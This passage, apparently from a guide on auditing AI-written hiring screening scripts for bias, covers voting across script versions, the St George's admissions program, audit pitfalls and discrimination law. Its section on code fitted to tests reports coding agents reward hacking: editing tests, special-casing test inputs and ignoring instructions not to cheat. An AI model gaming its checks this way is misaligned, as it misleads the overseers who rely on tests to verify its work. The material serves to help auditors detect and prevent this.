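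Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and combined each group's outputs by vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. They consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, one version with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-version average, and the median number of failures was zero with or without voting.

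The 5,452 groups that failed at least once matter more for an audit. Based on the published averages, they failed on about 416 inputs each, and none failed on more than 419. The shared fault accounts for 419 inputs in each language, so nearly all of these groups must have contained at least two versions with that fault. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but had almost no effect on the common one.

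Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a much wider set of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After discarding solutions that failed three basic tests, the researchers measured how much voting improved reliability, meaning the chance of passing every test for a problem. They compared the improvement with what independent failures would have allowed:

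effectiveness = actual gain / gain expected under independence.

An effectiveness of 1 would mean that voting achieved everything independence promises. Their results were:

| Versions | Reliability | Effectiveness, all groups | Effectiveness, same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | | |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Combining different models helped much more than changing the prompt. Mixing prompts, such as ones that asked for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution, raised the effectiveness of three-version groups only from 0.41 to 0.44. An auditor who asks one model to "write it differently this time" will therefore probably get similar mistakes.

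Versions can also look more different than they are. For one problem, 34 partly correct solutions failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Similarly, two screening scripts could reject different people because one uses graduation year and the other uses the date of a first job, even though both screen by age.

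The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models fall short of what N-version programming requires, because no combination of models beat the best single model. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, no group could have beaten the best version either, because 27 versions were already perfect. Voting protects someone who doesn't know which version is good from picking a terrible one, but it offers much less protection against a mistake that most versions make.

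Nogueira and colleagues regard their contest problems as a best case for independence because each is self-contained and has only one correct behaviour. They didn't test the largest models, and better models may make fewer mistakes in geometry. Fewer mistakes wouldn't necessarily reduce agreement on R5, which is a choice rather than an error.

### Do versions share bias as well as bugs?

No published study seems to compare generated screening scripts with each other to find group bias. Ron et al. and Nogueira et al. tested programs for which every input had a right answer, and neither measured discrimination. Most of the studies of biased code tested each program separately.

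Huang and colleagues' repeated requests to GPT-4-turbo allow a rough check, however. If each of the five functions per prompt had the same 52% chance of being biased by age, independently of the others, the results should have been quite different from those they found:

| Biased functions among the five | Expected under independence | Found |
|---|---|---|
| at least one | 97% of prompts | 84% |
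| all five | 4% of prompts | 18% |

The functions written from one prompt were therefore more alike than independent functions would be. Differences between the prompts could explain this, since some seem more likely than others to produce an age rule. Suppose that half of the prompts produced an age-biased function 82% of the time and the other half 22% of the time, which averages 52%. Even if the five functions from each prompt were otherwise independent, all five would be biased on 19% of prompts and at least one on 86%, close to what Huang and colleagues found.

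Comparing the five functions' results on suitable applicants could have exposed the bias wherever only some of the functions were biased. It might also have exposed some of the 18%, because two functions that both discriminate by age can use different age limits. But all these functions came from a single old model.

### What a majority vote does to a biased rule

A company might skip the investigation and simply let five versions vote on each applicant. In the example, this would remove the effect of R3 and R6, which only version 1 contains, and leave R4 and R5 in place. In general, the result depends on how often models write the rule. If each of *n* versions contains it with probability *p*, independently of the others, some versions will contain it and others won't with probability

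1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With five versions, the chances are:

| Chance that one version contains the rule | Versions differ | All five contain it | A majority contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| 58.7% | 92% | 7% | 66% |
| 88.3% | 46% | 54% | 98.7% |

The last two rows use the rates at which Bui and colleagues found sensitive fields influencing if-statement programs and machine-learning pipelines. Voting cuts a 20% risk to about 6% but raises an 88.3% risk to almost 99%. When more than half of the versions tend to contain a biased rule, a vote is more likely than a single script to follow it.

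Writing more versions helps differential testing but not voting. If each version has an 88.3% chance of using the field, the auditor would need 25 versions to have a 95% chance that at least one leaves it out. Most of those 25 would almost certainly still use the field, so a majority vote would not expose the problem. These calculations assume the versions are independent, so the chance of finding one without the field is probably lower when the specification suggests using it.

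Pipelines are harder to compare because two trained models with the same fields can still disagree about borderline applicants if they started from different random numbers or used different algorithms. The auditor can estimate this noise by training one version several times and counting how often its decisions change. A group's share of the disagreements between versions is weak evidence of bias unless it is clearly larger than the group's share of those changes.

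Voting also hides the disagreements, which are the most useful result of running several versions. Knight and Leveson describe a safer design, a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A company could stop the automatic decision and send the 60 disputed applications to a person. This wouldn't help the applicants whom all five versions reject because of R5.

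### The admissions program at St George's

A London medical school once relied on a screening program because it agreed with human assessors who shared its bias. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, studied how he and his colleagues chose whom to interview and wrote a program to imitate them. He wanted to save time and make the first screening of applicants more consistent. In 1979, the school had both the program and human assessors grade its applicants. Their grades agreed so closely that by 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

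*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reports a 90–95% correlation between the program's gradings and the selection panel's. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It gave women and applicants with non-European names worse scores regardless of their academic record. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected a bias already present in the selection process rather than introducing a new one.

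The school had in effect carried out a differential test and drawn the wrong conclusion. The program agreed with the panel because it was a copy of the panel's judgments, so their agreement couldn't reveal a bias they shared. Agreement wouldn't have proved much even if the panel had been fair. Lowry and Macpherson report that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year (3%) may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. A program that treated 3% of applicants unfairly and everyone else correctly would still agree with a fair panel on 97% of decisions. This comparison is approximate, because a correlation between gradings is different from a share of matching decisions. IEEE Spectrum reports the 90–95% as the share of cases in which the program and panel agreed, and gives the number of applicants as 2,500, which would make the affected share 2.4%.

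Comparing St George's with other schools would have been misleading too. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so it looked relatively fair. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring because of what it suggested about the other schools. They also point out that the proportion of ethnic minority students means little without the proportion among applicants, which nobody was recording.

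A swap test quickly exposed the bias. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020), a senior lecturer, recalls finding an administrator, William Evans, entering applications in November 1986. Collier asked him to list one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score became 37. A higher score was worse, and Evans told Collier that the first version would get an interview and the second would not.

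IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name cost an applicant 15 points, and that women lost 3 points on average. The two penalties add up to 18, the difference Collier saw. IEEE Spectrum describes them as points taken off the score, but if Collier remembers the numbers correctly, the program must have added them to it. His test couldn't separate the two penalties because it changed sex and ethnicity together. Two more runs, one changing only sex and the other only ethnicity, would have separated them.

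According to Collier, Evans had already raised the problem in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. According to IEEE Spectrum, an internal review at the school also found rules based on name and place of birth, but Franglen assured the reviewers that these came from past admissions data and would have only a marginal effect. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. In UK Parliament's *St. George's Medical School*, a minister said that the commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and that the school accepted the allegations as proven.

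A company can repeat the school's mistake by asking an agent to write a script that imitates its recruiters and then judging it by how often it agrees with them. If the recruiters have been rejecting women with career breaks, a script with R5 will score better than one without it.

### Choosing a better comparison

Auditors can reduce shared faults by making the versions substantially different. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest using different models as a first step. This may also help expose bias, since Rabbi and colleagues found that race-biased code favoured different groups depending on the model. Scripts that favour different groups will produce different decisions about the same applicants.

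Using different models doesn't change the vague phrases in the specification, so the auditor can also vary the specification itself. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project that used two independent specifications of the same program. In another project, one person wrote all the specifications in three specification languages, and Knight and Leveson considered these independent only in syntax. Two managers at the example company could separately write down what the support desk needs. One might write "can work on site" and the other "can get to the office by 9 a.m.", and an agent may be less likely to turn the second phrase into a list of postcodes. However, if both managers want people without career breaks, both specifications will include that preference.

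The auditor can also write a simple reference version by hand, much as Knight and Leveson used a reference program. It needs only R1 and R2, the two rules that come from clear instructions. On the pool of 500 men and 500 women in the previous section, it would pass 320 men and 315 women, while the full script passes 200 men and 150 women. The two disagree about 120 men and 165 women. Each disagreement comes from R3, R4, R5 or R6, so the comparison can expose a rule even if every generated version contains it. The reference version isn't necessarily the right one, since the company does want people who can work on site, but the comparison identifies every applicant who met the two clear criteria and was rejected for another reason.

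A company can compare later scripts against one it has audited thoroughly. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, describe how engineers at Google run two versions of software on the same input. If the agent rewrites the support-desk script next month, the auditor can run both versions on the same applications and investigate every changed decision. This can catch R6 if the rewrite adds it, but not R5 if the first audit missed it and the rewrite keeps it, because both scripts will reject the same people.

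## Why might a script pass its audit and treat real applicants differently?

A script can pass its audit and still treat real applicants differently because the audit used different records, a different computer or a different version of the code. Most of these differences are accidental. But coding agents sometimes write code that passes their tests without doing the task, and in one well-known case, a car company installed software that recognised the official test.

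### Blank fields

Suppose an auditor invents 1,000 applicants but leaves the employment-gap column empty. If the software loads each blank as NaN, the marker for a missing number, R5 rejects nobody. According to pandas' *Working with missing data*, comparisons with this value always return false, so the condition "more than 12" is never true. If the invented applicants otherwise resemble the earlier pool of 500 men and 500 women, the script passes 42% of the men and 40% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.95. The ratio is 0.75 for real applicants, who fill in the column.

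A blank can also have other effects, depending on how the software stores it and how the agent wrote the rule:

| What the script does with a blank gap | Result for that applicant |
|---|---|
| loads it as NaN and rejects gaps over 12 | passes R5 |
| loads it as NaN and keeps only gaps of 12 or less | rejected |
| loads it as `None` and compares it with 12 | the script stops with an error |
| replaces it with 0 first | passes R5 |
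| replaces it with the average gap first | depends on the other applicants |
| deletes rows with blanks first | rejected |

The error in the third row is inconvenient, but it at least alerts somebody to the problem.

The first two rows are more dangerous because they give the same answers on complete records, so an audit set without blanks won't show the difference. In use, the second version rejects everyone who leaves the field empty, which could include people who left it blank because they have never had a gap.

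An auditor should count the blanks in each column of the real data and reproduce them in the audit set. It also helps to take one applicant who passes and blank out each field in turn.

### Formats, settings and library versions

R2 checks `not a["has_certificate"]`, which works if the field holds Python's `True` or `False`. If the application form exports the words "yes" and "no" instead, R2 rejects nobody, because Python treats any non-empty text as true. R4 compares postcodes exactly, so it rejects a local applicant who types "a1" or adds a space after "A1". Invented records rarely contain such typing differences if their postcodes come from a list.

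The audit set can also lack categories that real applicants fall into. If the company adds an evening shift after the audit, nobody has tested how the script treats the people who apply for it. The safest way to find format problems is to put the invented applicants through the same form, export and loading step as real ones.

The same code can even give different results on the same records if the library versions differ. For example, pandas has a newer marker for missing values, called NA. Since version 1.0.2, a filter has treated an NA result as false and removed the row, as pandas' *Nullable Boolean Data Type* explains. According to an earlier edition of that page, the filter would stop with an error.

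pandas 3.0 made larger changes. Suppose an agent wrote R5 in this form:

```python
df["keep"][df["longest_gap_months"] > 12] = False
```

This line may or may not change the table in older versions, and it never does in version 3.0. An auditor using version 3.0 would find that R5 has no effect, while R5 could still be rejecting people on the company's server if the server runs an older version.

Version 3.0 also gives text columns a different type. A cleaning step that removes stray spaces from every column of the old type may skip the postcodes, and R4 would then reject more people. The default unit for dates is now generally the microsecond instead of the nanosecond, so a script that calculates ages from raw date values could get them wrong by a factor of 1,000.

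Settings outside the code can have similar effects. The company might keep the twelve-month limit in a separate file, and the auditor's copy might have it set to 24. If a script shortlists the top 20, whether it selects an applicant also depends on who else is in the batch.

### Changes after the audit

A script may look up postcodes in a table that another department maintains, or send cover letters to a language model that its provider updates. If the table or model changes after the audit, the script's decisions can change even though its code stays the same. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, mention a similar case, a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

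The agent may also rewrite the script. A likely reason is a crash on a blank field, which a manager would probably ask the agent to fix. The agent might change only the faulty line, or it might rewrite the whole file and add a new rule. By repeating their requests, Huang and colleagues showed how often a model's answers to the same prompt differ in whether they discriminate.

### Code fitted to its tests

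Suppose the auditor gives the agent the 64 pairs from the swap test and tells it to keep editing until none flips. The proper repair would be to delete R6, but the agent could instead write code that gives acceptable answers on those 64 pairs and still rejects other women who apply for nights. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this visible-test overfitting and defines it as behaviour specialised to the tests the agent can see.

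In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found agents gaming their tests. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suggests that seeing the scoring code made RE-Bench easier for o3 to exploit, but adds that the tasks were also harder and the setup was different. Its detection methods missed some cases, so the true rates may be higher.

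*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tasks that they could pass only by cheating. One version changed a single expected answer in the tests to contradict the written task, and told the models to follow the written task and not to modify the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing large software projects, but on only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which are short programming problems.

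A screening script is closer in size to the short problems, and the agent can usually pass honestly by deleting R6, so the 76% is a poor estimate of how often an agent would cheat on a swap test. The risk may be higher if the company asks for equal pass rates while its specification requires "a steady work history", because the agent may then find no rule that satisfies both.

On these SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models cheated mostly by writing code that handled the test cases differently from other inputs, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. An auditor who keeps a separate copy of the tests is protected against edited tests, but not against code written to treat the test cases differently.

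Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared tests that agents could see with tests that they couldn't. Their 30 tasks ranged from a program of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the held-out tests combined those features as the specification required. They measured

Δ = *s*<sub>visible</sub> − *s*<sub>held-out</sub>,

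where each *s* is the share of tests that the program passes.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever model they used. The largest gap (Δ) was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking. A program that wasn't written to game the visible tests can still fail the held-out ones because its parts don't work together. The effect for an auditor is much the same either way. If the visible tests change gender only for people who apply for the day shift, a script with R6 passes them all but fails a test that changes gender for someone who applies for the night shift.

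### Do instructions prevent it?

The evidence on whether instructions reduce cheating looks contradictory. Telling o3 not to cheat and to solve one of the tasks as intended made almost no difference in METR's tests. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. By contrast, a strict prompt from Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on the short problems with contradictory tests, and o3's from over 85% to 33%.

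The strict prompt forbade cheating, but it also gave the model an alternative, which was to stop and explain any test that contradicted the task. In another experiment, on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, models could end a task by asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

A company that asks an agent to repair a biased script should therefore invite it to report any conflict between the specification and the tests. These rates come from models released in 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, so the company should still test the script on records the agent hasn't seen.

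### Software that recognises a test

People can also deliberately make software behave well only during a test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software on certain diesel cars that detected emissions testing and turned on the full emissions controls only then. The cars met the standards in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015.

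The laboratory measured the cars' emissions correctly, but it was wrong to assume that the cars would behave the same way on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software responsible after independent analysis.

Godinot and colleagues describe a related case that needed no special software in the product. They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam adverts, ran the same searches, and deleted the adverts it found. As a result, the regulators' searches made the service look better than it was.

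Nobody seems to have documented a screening script that detects when it is being audited. But an outside auditor should allow for the possibility, especially if the supplier has money at stake and keeps the code secret.

### What a finite set of records can show

Two scripts can give identical answers on every test record and different answers on a record that wasn't tested. Running a script on test records therefore can't prove how it treats other records. An auditor can establish that by reading the code or proving a property of it, provided the company runs that same code.

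Statistics can support a weaker claim, such as the rule of three's upper bound of about 3/*n* on the flip rate. But this bound holds for real applicants only if the auditor draws test records from the same distribution as real ones and the script treats test and real records alike.

A calculation shows how much a missing kind of record matters. Suppose a share *u* of real applicants belongs to a kind that the audit set lacks, such as people who leave the gap blank. The flip rate in use is

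*p*<sub>use</sub> = (1 − *u*) *p*<sub>seen</sub> + *u* *p*<sub>unseen</sub>.

The audit limits *p*<sub>seen</sub> to about 3/*n* but leaves *p*<sub>unseen</sub> anywhere between 0 and 1, so the most that the auditor can claim is

*p*<sub>use</sub> ≤ (1 − *u*)(3/*n*) + *u*.

If *u* is 2%, a clean test of 1,500 pairs puts the bound at about 2.2%. A million pairs of the same kinds would lower it only to 2.0%. The auditor would learn much more by testing a few hundred records with blanks. If the script can tell audit records from real ones, *u* is effectively 100% and the test gives no bound.

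### Fixing the version

The simplest defence against later changes is to record exactly what the auditor tested. A hash is a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a different string. This code prints a hash for each file that affects the decisions:

```python
import hashlib
from pathlib import Path

FILES = ["screen.py", "postcodes.csv", "settings.json", "requirements.txt"]

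for name in FILES:
    print(name, hashlib.sha256(Path(name).read_bytes()).hexdigest())
```

The last file should list the exact version of every library. If the company recalculates the hashes before each batch and refuses to run the script when one has changed, a rewrite by the agent can't go into use unnoticed.

Hashes don't cover a language model or web service on someone else's computer, or detect changes to the application form. An outsider who receives the right hashes still has to trust the company's claim that it ran those files.

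### Testing the deployed copy and replaying real records

An auditor can also send invented applications through the live system, as the iTutorGroup applicant did with her second application. This tests the form, the loading step, the libraries and the settings together, and would reveal that R2 accepts the word "no". But live tests take up recruiters' time, and if the script ranks people, an invented applicant may displace a real one. An auditor can therefore send only a limited number, and a few hundred won't reliably expose a rule as rare as R6.

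Replaying past applications avoids these costs. The company saves each record exactly as the script received it, including blanks, along with the decision. The auditor first runs the audited script on the unchanged records and compares its decisions with the saved ones. If the script uses no random numbers or outside services, every decision should match, and a mismatch means the company used different code, data or settings. If 1% of past decisions differ, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, though a laptop can usually replay all the past applications.

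The auditor then repeats the swap tests on the same records. These records contain real typing errors and real combinations of fields, so they avoid some of the faults of invented applicants. But they cover only people who have already applied, and omit anyone the loading step removed before logging. A company could also falsify the log, so an outside auditor needs some decisions from another source, such as applicants who kept their rejection letters.

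### Keeping test records from the agent

An agent can't fit its code to records it has never seen. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, withholds a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but didn't stop them from writing special cases.

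A compromise is to show the agent some records and withhold others drawn in the same way. Suppose the script flips on none of 500 visible pairs and on nine of 500 hidden ones. If it treated both sets alike, the chance of all nine flips falling in the hidden set would be (1/2)<sup>9</sup>, or about 0.2%. The auditor should then look for code tailored to the visible records.

Ten hidden cases may be enough for a programming problem but are too few here. If R6 causes a flip on 0.2% of random pairs, ten pairs have only a 2% chance of revealing it. The hidden records also stop being useful once the auditor tells the agent which ones failed, so each round of repairs needs new ones. Hiding records does not address accidental differences in format or version.

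### Comparing which branches run

If every gap in the audit set is blank, a coverage tool will show the auditor that R5 never rejected anyone, so the test didn't cover it.

Code fitted to its tests runs on the test records but may never run on real ones, so the auditor should also run the coverage tool on real records and read any branch that only test records use. *The Verification Horizon* lists conditions that mention sample inputs, expected text or file locations as signs of this problem. A particular person's name or applicant number would be a similar sign, because a screening script has little reason to contain either.

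A language model can help read the script's code. In *ImpossibleBench*, model-based monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on large software projects. This approach fails if the script contains a trained model, because every record goes through the same lines of code whatever the model has learned.

### Comparing the audit with actual use

The company can also check whether real applicants pass at the rates the audit predicted. In the blank-field example, the audit predicted that 40% of women would pass. If 150 of the first 500 women pass, the rate is 30%. The standard error for 500 people is √(0.4 × 0.6/500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points, so the 10-point difference is more than four standard errors.

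Counting how many applicants each rule rejects is more informative. In the audit, R5 rejected none of the 1,000 applicants, but in use it rejects 60 of the 1,000 (10 men and 50 women). The company can see at once which rule to investigate, without knowing anyone's sex. It can also set a limit in advance and stop the script when a rule rejects far more people than expected.

Monitoring works only after the script has made real decisions, so some people may already have lost an interview. Pass rates may also change for reasons other than discrimination, such as a new advert that attracts less experienced applicants. They will rarely reveal R6, because it affects so few people.

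### Auditing a supplier that might cheat

An outside auditor often can't read the script and has to send records to a supplier and trust the answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate how easily a dishonest supplier could pass such an audit. Suppose the test allows a gap of ε between two groups' selection rates and the true gap is *d*. One changed answer can move the gap by at most 1/*n*<sub>min</sub>, where *n*<sub>min</sub> is the number of records in the smaller group. The supplier must therefore change at least

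(*d* − ε) *n*<sub>min</sub>

answers, rounded up. With 200 women and 200 men and a gap one percentage point above the limit, two false answers are enough.

The auditor can include some records whose true answers are already known, for instance from the supplier's public service. If there are *k* of these among *n* records, the supplier changes *m* answers, and each known record has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching a false answer is

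1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For two changes among 400 records, five known answers and *q* = 0.8, this is only about 2%.

The auditor can force more changes by hiding the audit set inside a larger set. In the protocol of Godinot and colleagues, the supplier has to answer, say, 2,000 records and commit to the answers cryptographically. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them by private information retrieval, which prevents the supplier from learning which 400 and so from correcting only those.

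Their formula shows that 220 changes are enough for a 95% chance of passing in this example, but making that many raises the chance of detection to about 37%. The proof doesn't show that all 220 are necessary. A standard sampling calculation suggests that about 84 would be enough if selection rates are near 50%, and the chance of detection would then be about 16%. In simulations on three datasets, using the same formula, the protocol often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but that chance was still very small when one group made up only 8% of the records.

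*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers the worst case, in which the supplier recognises every audit record. The auditor can defend against this by judging whether the answers are plausible, given what is known about the records. For a screening service, the auditor might know how human recruiters judged the same applicants. This works only if the supplier can't predict what the auditor will consider plausible.

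A script may also pass because of which records were chosen for the audit. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that someone who controls the sample can make it look representative and satisfy a fairness limit that the full dataset violates. Auditors should therefore choose past records themselves and take large samples, because manipulation is harder to hide in them.

### Cryptographic proof

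A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A supplier could use one to prove that its model meets a fairness limit while keeping the model private. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that produced such a proof for a neural network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The system calculates a bound on unfairness from the parameters and summary information about the inputs, without using a specific dataset.

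A proof about one model doesn't show that the supplier uses that model for real decisions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) analyses OATH, a system that addresses this by involving the service's users. The auditor receives cryptographic commitments to the users' queries and the answers they got, and can later check that the answers came from the certified model. The paper warns that a supplier who chooses the data for the original fairness check can forge data that make the model look fair.

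Secure hardware can also show which program ran, but Godinot and colleagues point out that the auditor then has to trust the manufacturer. For a twenty-line script, an auditor with legal access to the code and the original applications can often rerun the decisions instead of using these methods.

None of these methods helps much if the auditor is dishonest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a case where several auditors combine their results and one of them secretly works with the company. A cryptographic proof can show that this auditor did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the numbers came from the company's real answers.

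## Which legal questions can these tests answer?

A swap test can show that R6 rejects a woman and passes an otherwise identical man. Whether the company broke the law also depends on other facts, some of which aren't in the script.

Discrimination law in the United States recognises two main kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. European law calls these direct and indirect discrimination. Swap tests and static scans mostly produce evidence of disparate treatment, and impact ratios produce evidence of disparate impact.

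### Evidence for each kind of claim

*Mobley v. Workday* is a closely watched US case on screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out what each kind of claim requires.

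To claim disparate treatment, an applicant must show that they belong to a protected group, were qualified and were rejected. They must also show that the employer treated similar people outside the group better, or point to other circumstances that suggest discrimination. A swap test supplies an ideal comparison because the two applicants differ only in gender. The auditor should start from records with the experience and certificate the job requires, since a changed decision for an unqualified applicant would not meet the qualification requirement.

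To show disparate impact, a plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity. An impact ratio and a significance test provide evidence of the disparity. Removing one rule at a time provides evidence on the other two points. For example, removing R5 raised the women's ratio from 0.75 to 0.95. Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination by race and sex, lets a plaintiff challenge a whole selection process only if its parts can't be separated for analysis. The rules of a short script are easy to separate, so a court would probably expect the plaintiff to name R5.

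The company couldn't defend R5 by hiring equal numbers of men and women at the end. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected that defence for an exam that disproportionately screened out Black candidates.

R5 could also lead to a disability claim. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that in March 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed one Mobley plaintiff's claim because the complaint didn't allege that the software could detect her cancer or asthma. The plaintiffs then alleged that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that Lin let the amended claim proceed in June. She ruled only that the plaintiffs had permission to add these allegations and did not decide whether they were true. A long employment gap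 can also be a sign of illness. Federal disability law covers criteria that tend to screen out even one individual with a disability, so such a claim may not need a group ratio.

### Can a company intend a rule it never read?

US law usually requires intent for disparate treatment, and a test of the script's outputs can't establish what anyone intended. R6 is a difficult case because the company didn't ask for it and may not know it exists.

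One reading is that the company is liable anyway. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a policy that openly classifies people by sex is disparate treatment even if the employer has no hostile motive. R6 openly classifies by sex, and the company applied it. The other reading is that a company can't adopt a policy without knowing about it. At a hearing in the Mobley case, the judge described a vendor whose tool secretly rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this before an applicant could sue it for intentional discrimination. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this gap in liability as a reason to hold vendors liable, but when a script is generated, the vendor may not know what it does either.

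An audit changes the company's position. If it finds R6 and the company keeps using the script, the company can no longer plead ignorance.

R3 raises a different problem because it uses graduation year, not age. Under *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), an employer that acts on a feature other than age doesn't commit disparate treatment by age, even if the two are correlated. The decision left open whether this holds when the employer uses the feature because it expects to exclude older people. A coherent swap shows that R3 excludes older graduates, but not whether anyone chose the rule for that reason. An email from the manager asking for "recent graduates only" would be much better evidence of that.

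A company can know that its tool has an unequal effect without intending that effect. The court dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims on this ground, although he argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects. An impact ratio of 0.75 in the company's files therefore doesn't prove disparate treatment.

European law doesn't require a discriminatory motive for direct discrimination, so a swap test comes closer to settling a claim there. The test still can't show whether an exception applies. EU law allows some direct differences in treatment by age if they are justified, but far fewer by sex.

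### Does the job need the rule?

Once a plaintiff proves disparate impact under Title VII, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In age cases, the employer need only show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove. EU law requires the practice to have a legitimate aim and to be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

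None of the tests measures how well people do the job, so the company needs other data. Suppose it has hired 160 people without long employment gaps and 40 with them, and that 80% of the first group and 75% of the second stayed for at least a year. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/160 + 0.75 × 0.25/40) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 percentage points. The observed gap of five points could easily be chance, so these records give little support to R5. They don't prove that it is useless, because 40 people are too few to rule out a real difference of ten points. If R5 has always been in place, the company will have no data on people with long gaps.

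R3 would be harder to defend than R5, because nothing in the specification calls for it.

### Rerunning the script with a different rule

Even a justified rule can be unlawful under Title VII if the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative that also serves the employer's needs and the employer refuses to adopt it. A saved script makes such alternatives cheap to test. The following code uses the dictionary of rules from the impact-ratio section and replaces R5 with four candidates in turn:

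```python
ALTERNATIVES = {
    "no gap over 12 months": lambda a: a["longest_gap_months"] <= 12,
    "no gap over 24 months": lambda a: a["longest_gap_months"] <= 24,
    "18 months in last job": lambda a: a["last_job_months"] >= 18,
    "no such rule": lambda a: True,
}

for name, rule in ALTERNATIVES.items():
    trial = {**RULES, "R5": rule}
    m, w = (sum(all(ok(a) for ok in trial.values()) for a in group)
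            for group in (men, women))
    print(name, m, w, (w / len(women)) / (m / len(men)))
```

The third candidate needs a column that the company's spreadsheet lacks, so the company would have to ask applicants for the information. On the pool of 500 men and 500 women, the results might be:

| Rule in place of R5 | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| no gap over 12 months (R5 itself) | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
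| no gap over 24 months | 206 | 180 | 0.87 |
| 18 months in last job | 190 | 178 | 0.94 |
| no such rule | 210 | 200 | 0.95 |

The last-job rule nearly closes the gap and still tests for steadiness, but it rejects only 42 of the 410 people who meet the other criteria, while R5 rejects 60. For a fairer comparison, the auditor could raise the minimum time in the last job until the rule also rejected 60. If the auditor tries dozens of rules and keeps the one with the best ratio, part of the improvement will be due to luck, so that rule needs a second test on different applicants.

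The table is evidence of a smaller disparity, but it doesn't show that the alternative selects equally good workers. The company would need data on past hires to establish that. If the company sees convincing evidence and keeps R5 anyway, the plaintiff can use that decision as evidence that it refused the alternative.

Scripts written separately from the same specification can also provide alternatives. If one of five versions has a better impact ratio and meets the company's needs equally well, the company would struggle to argue that it had no alternative.

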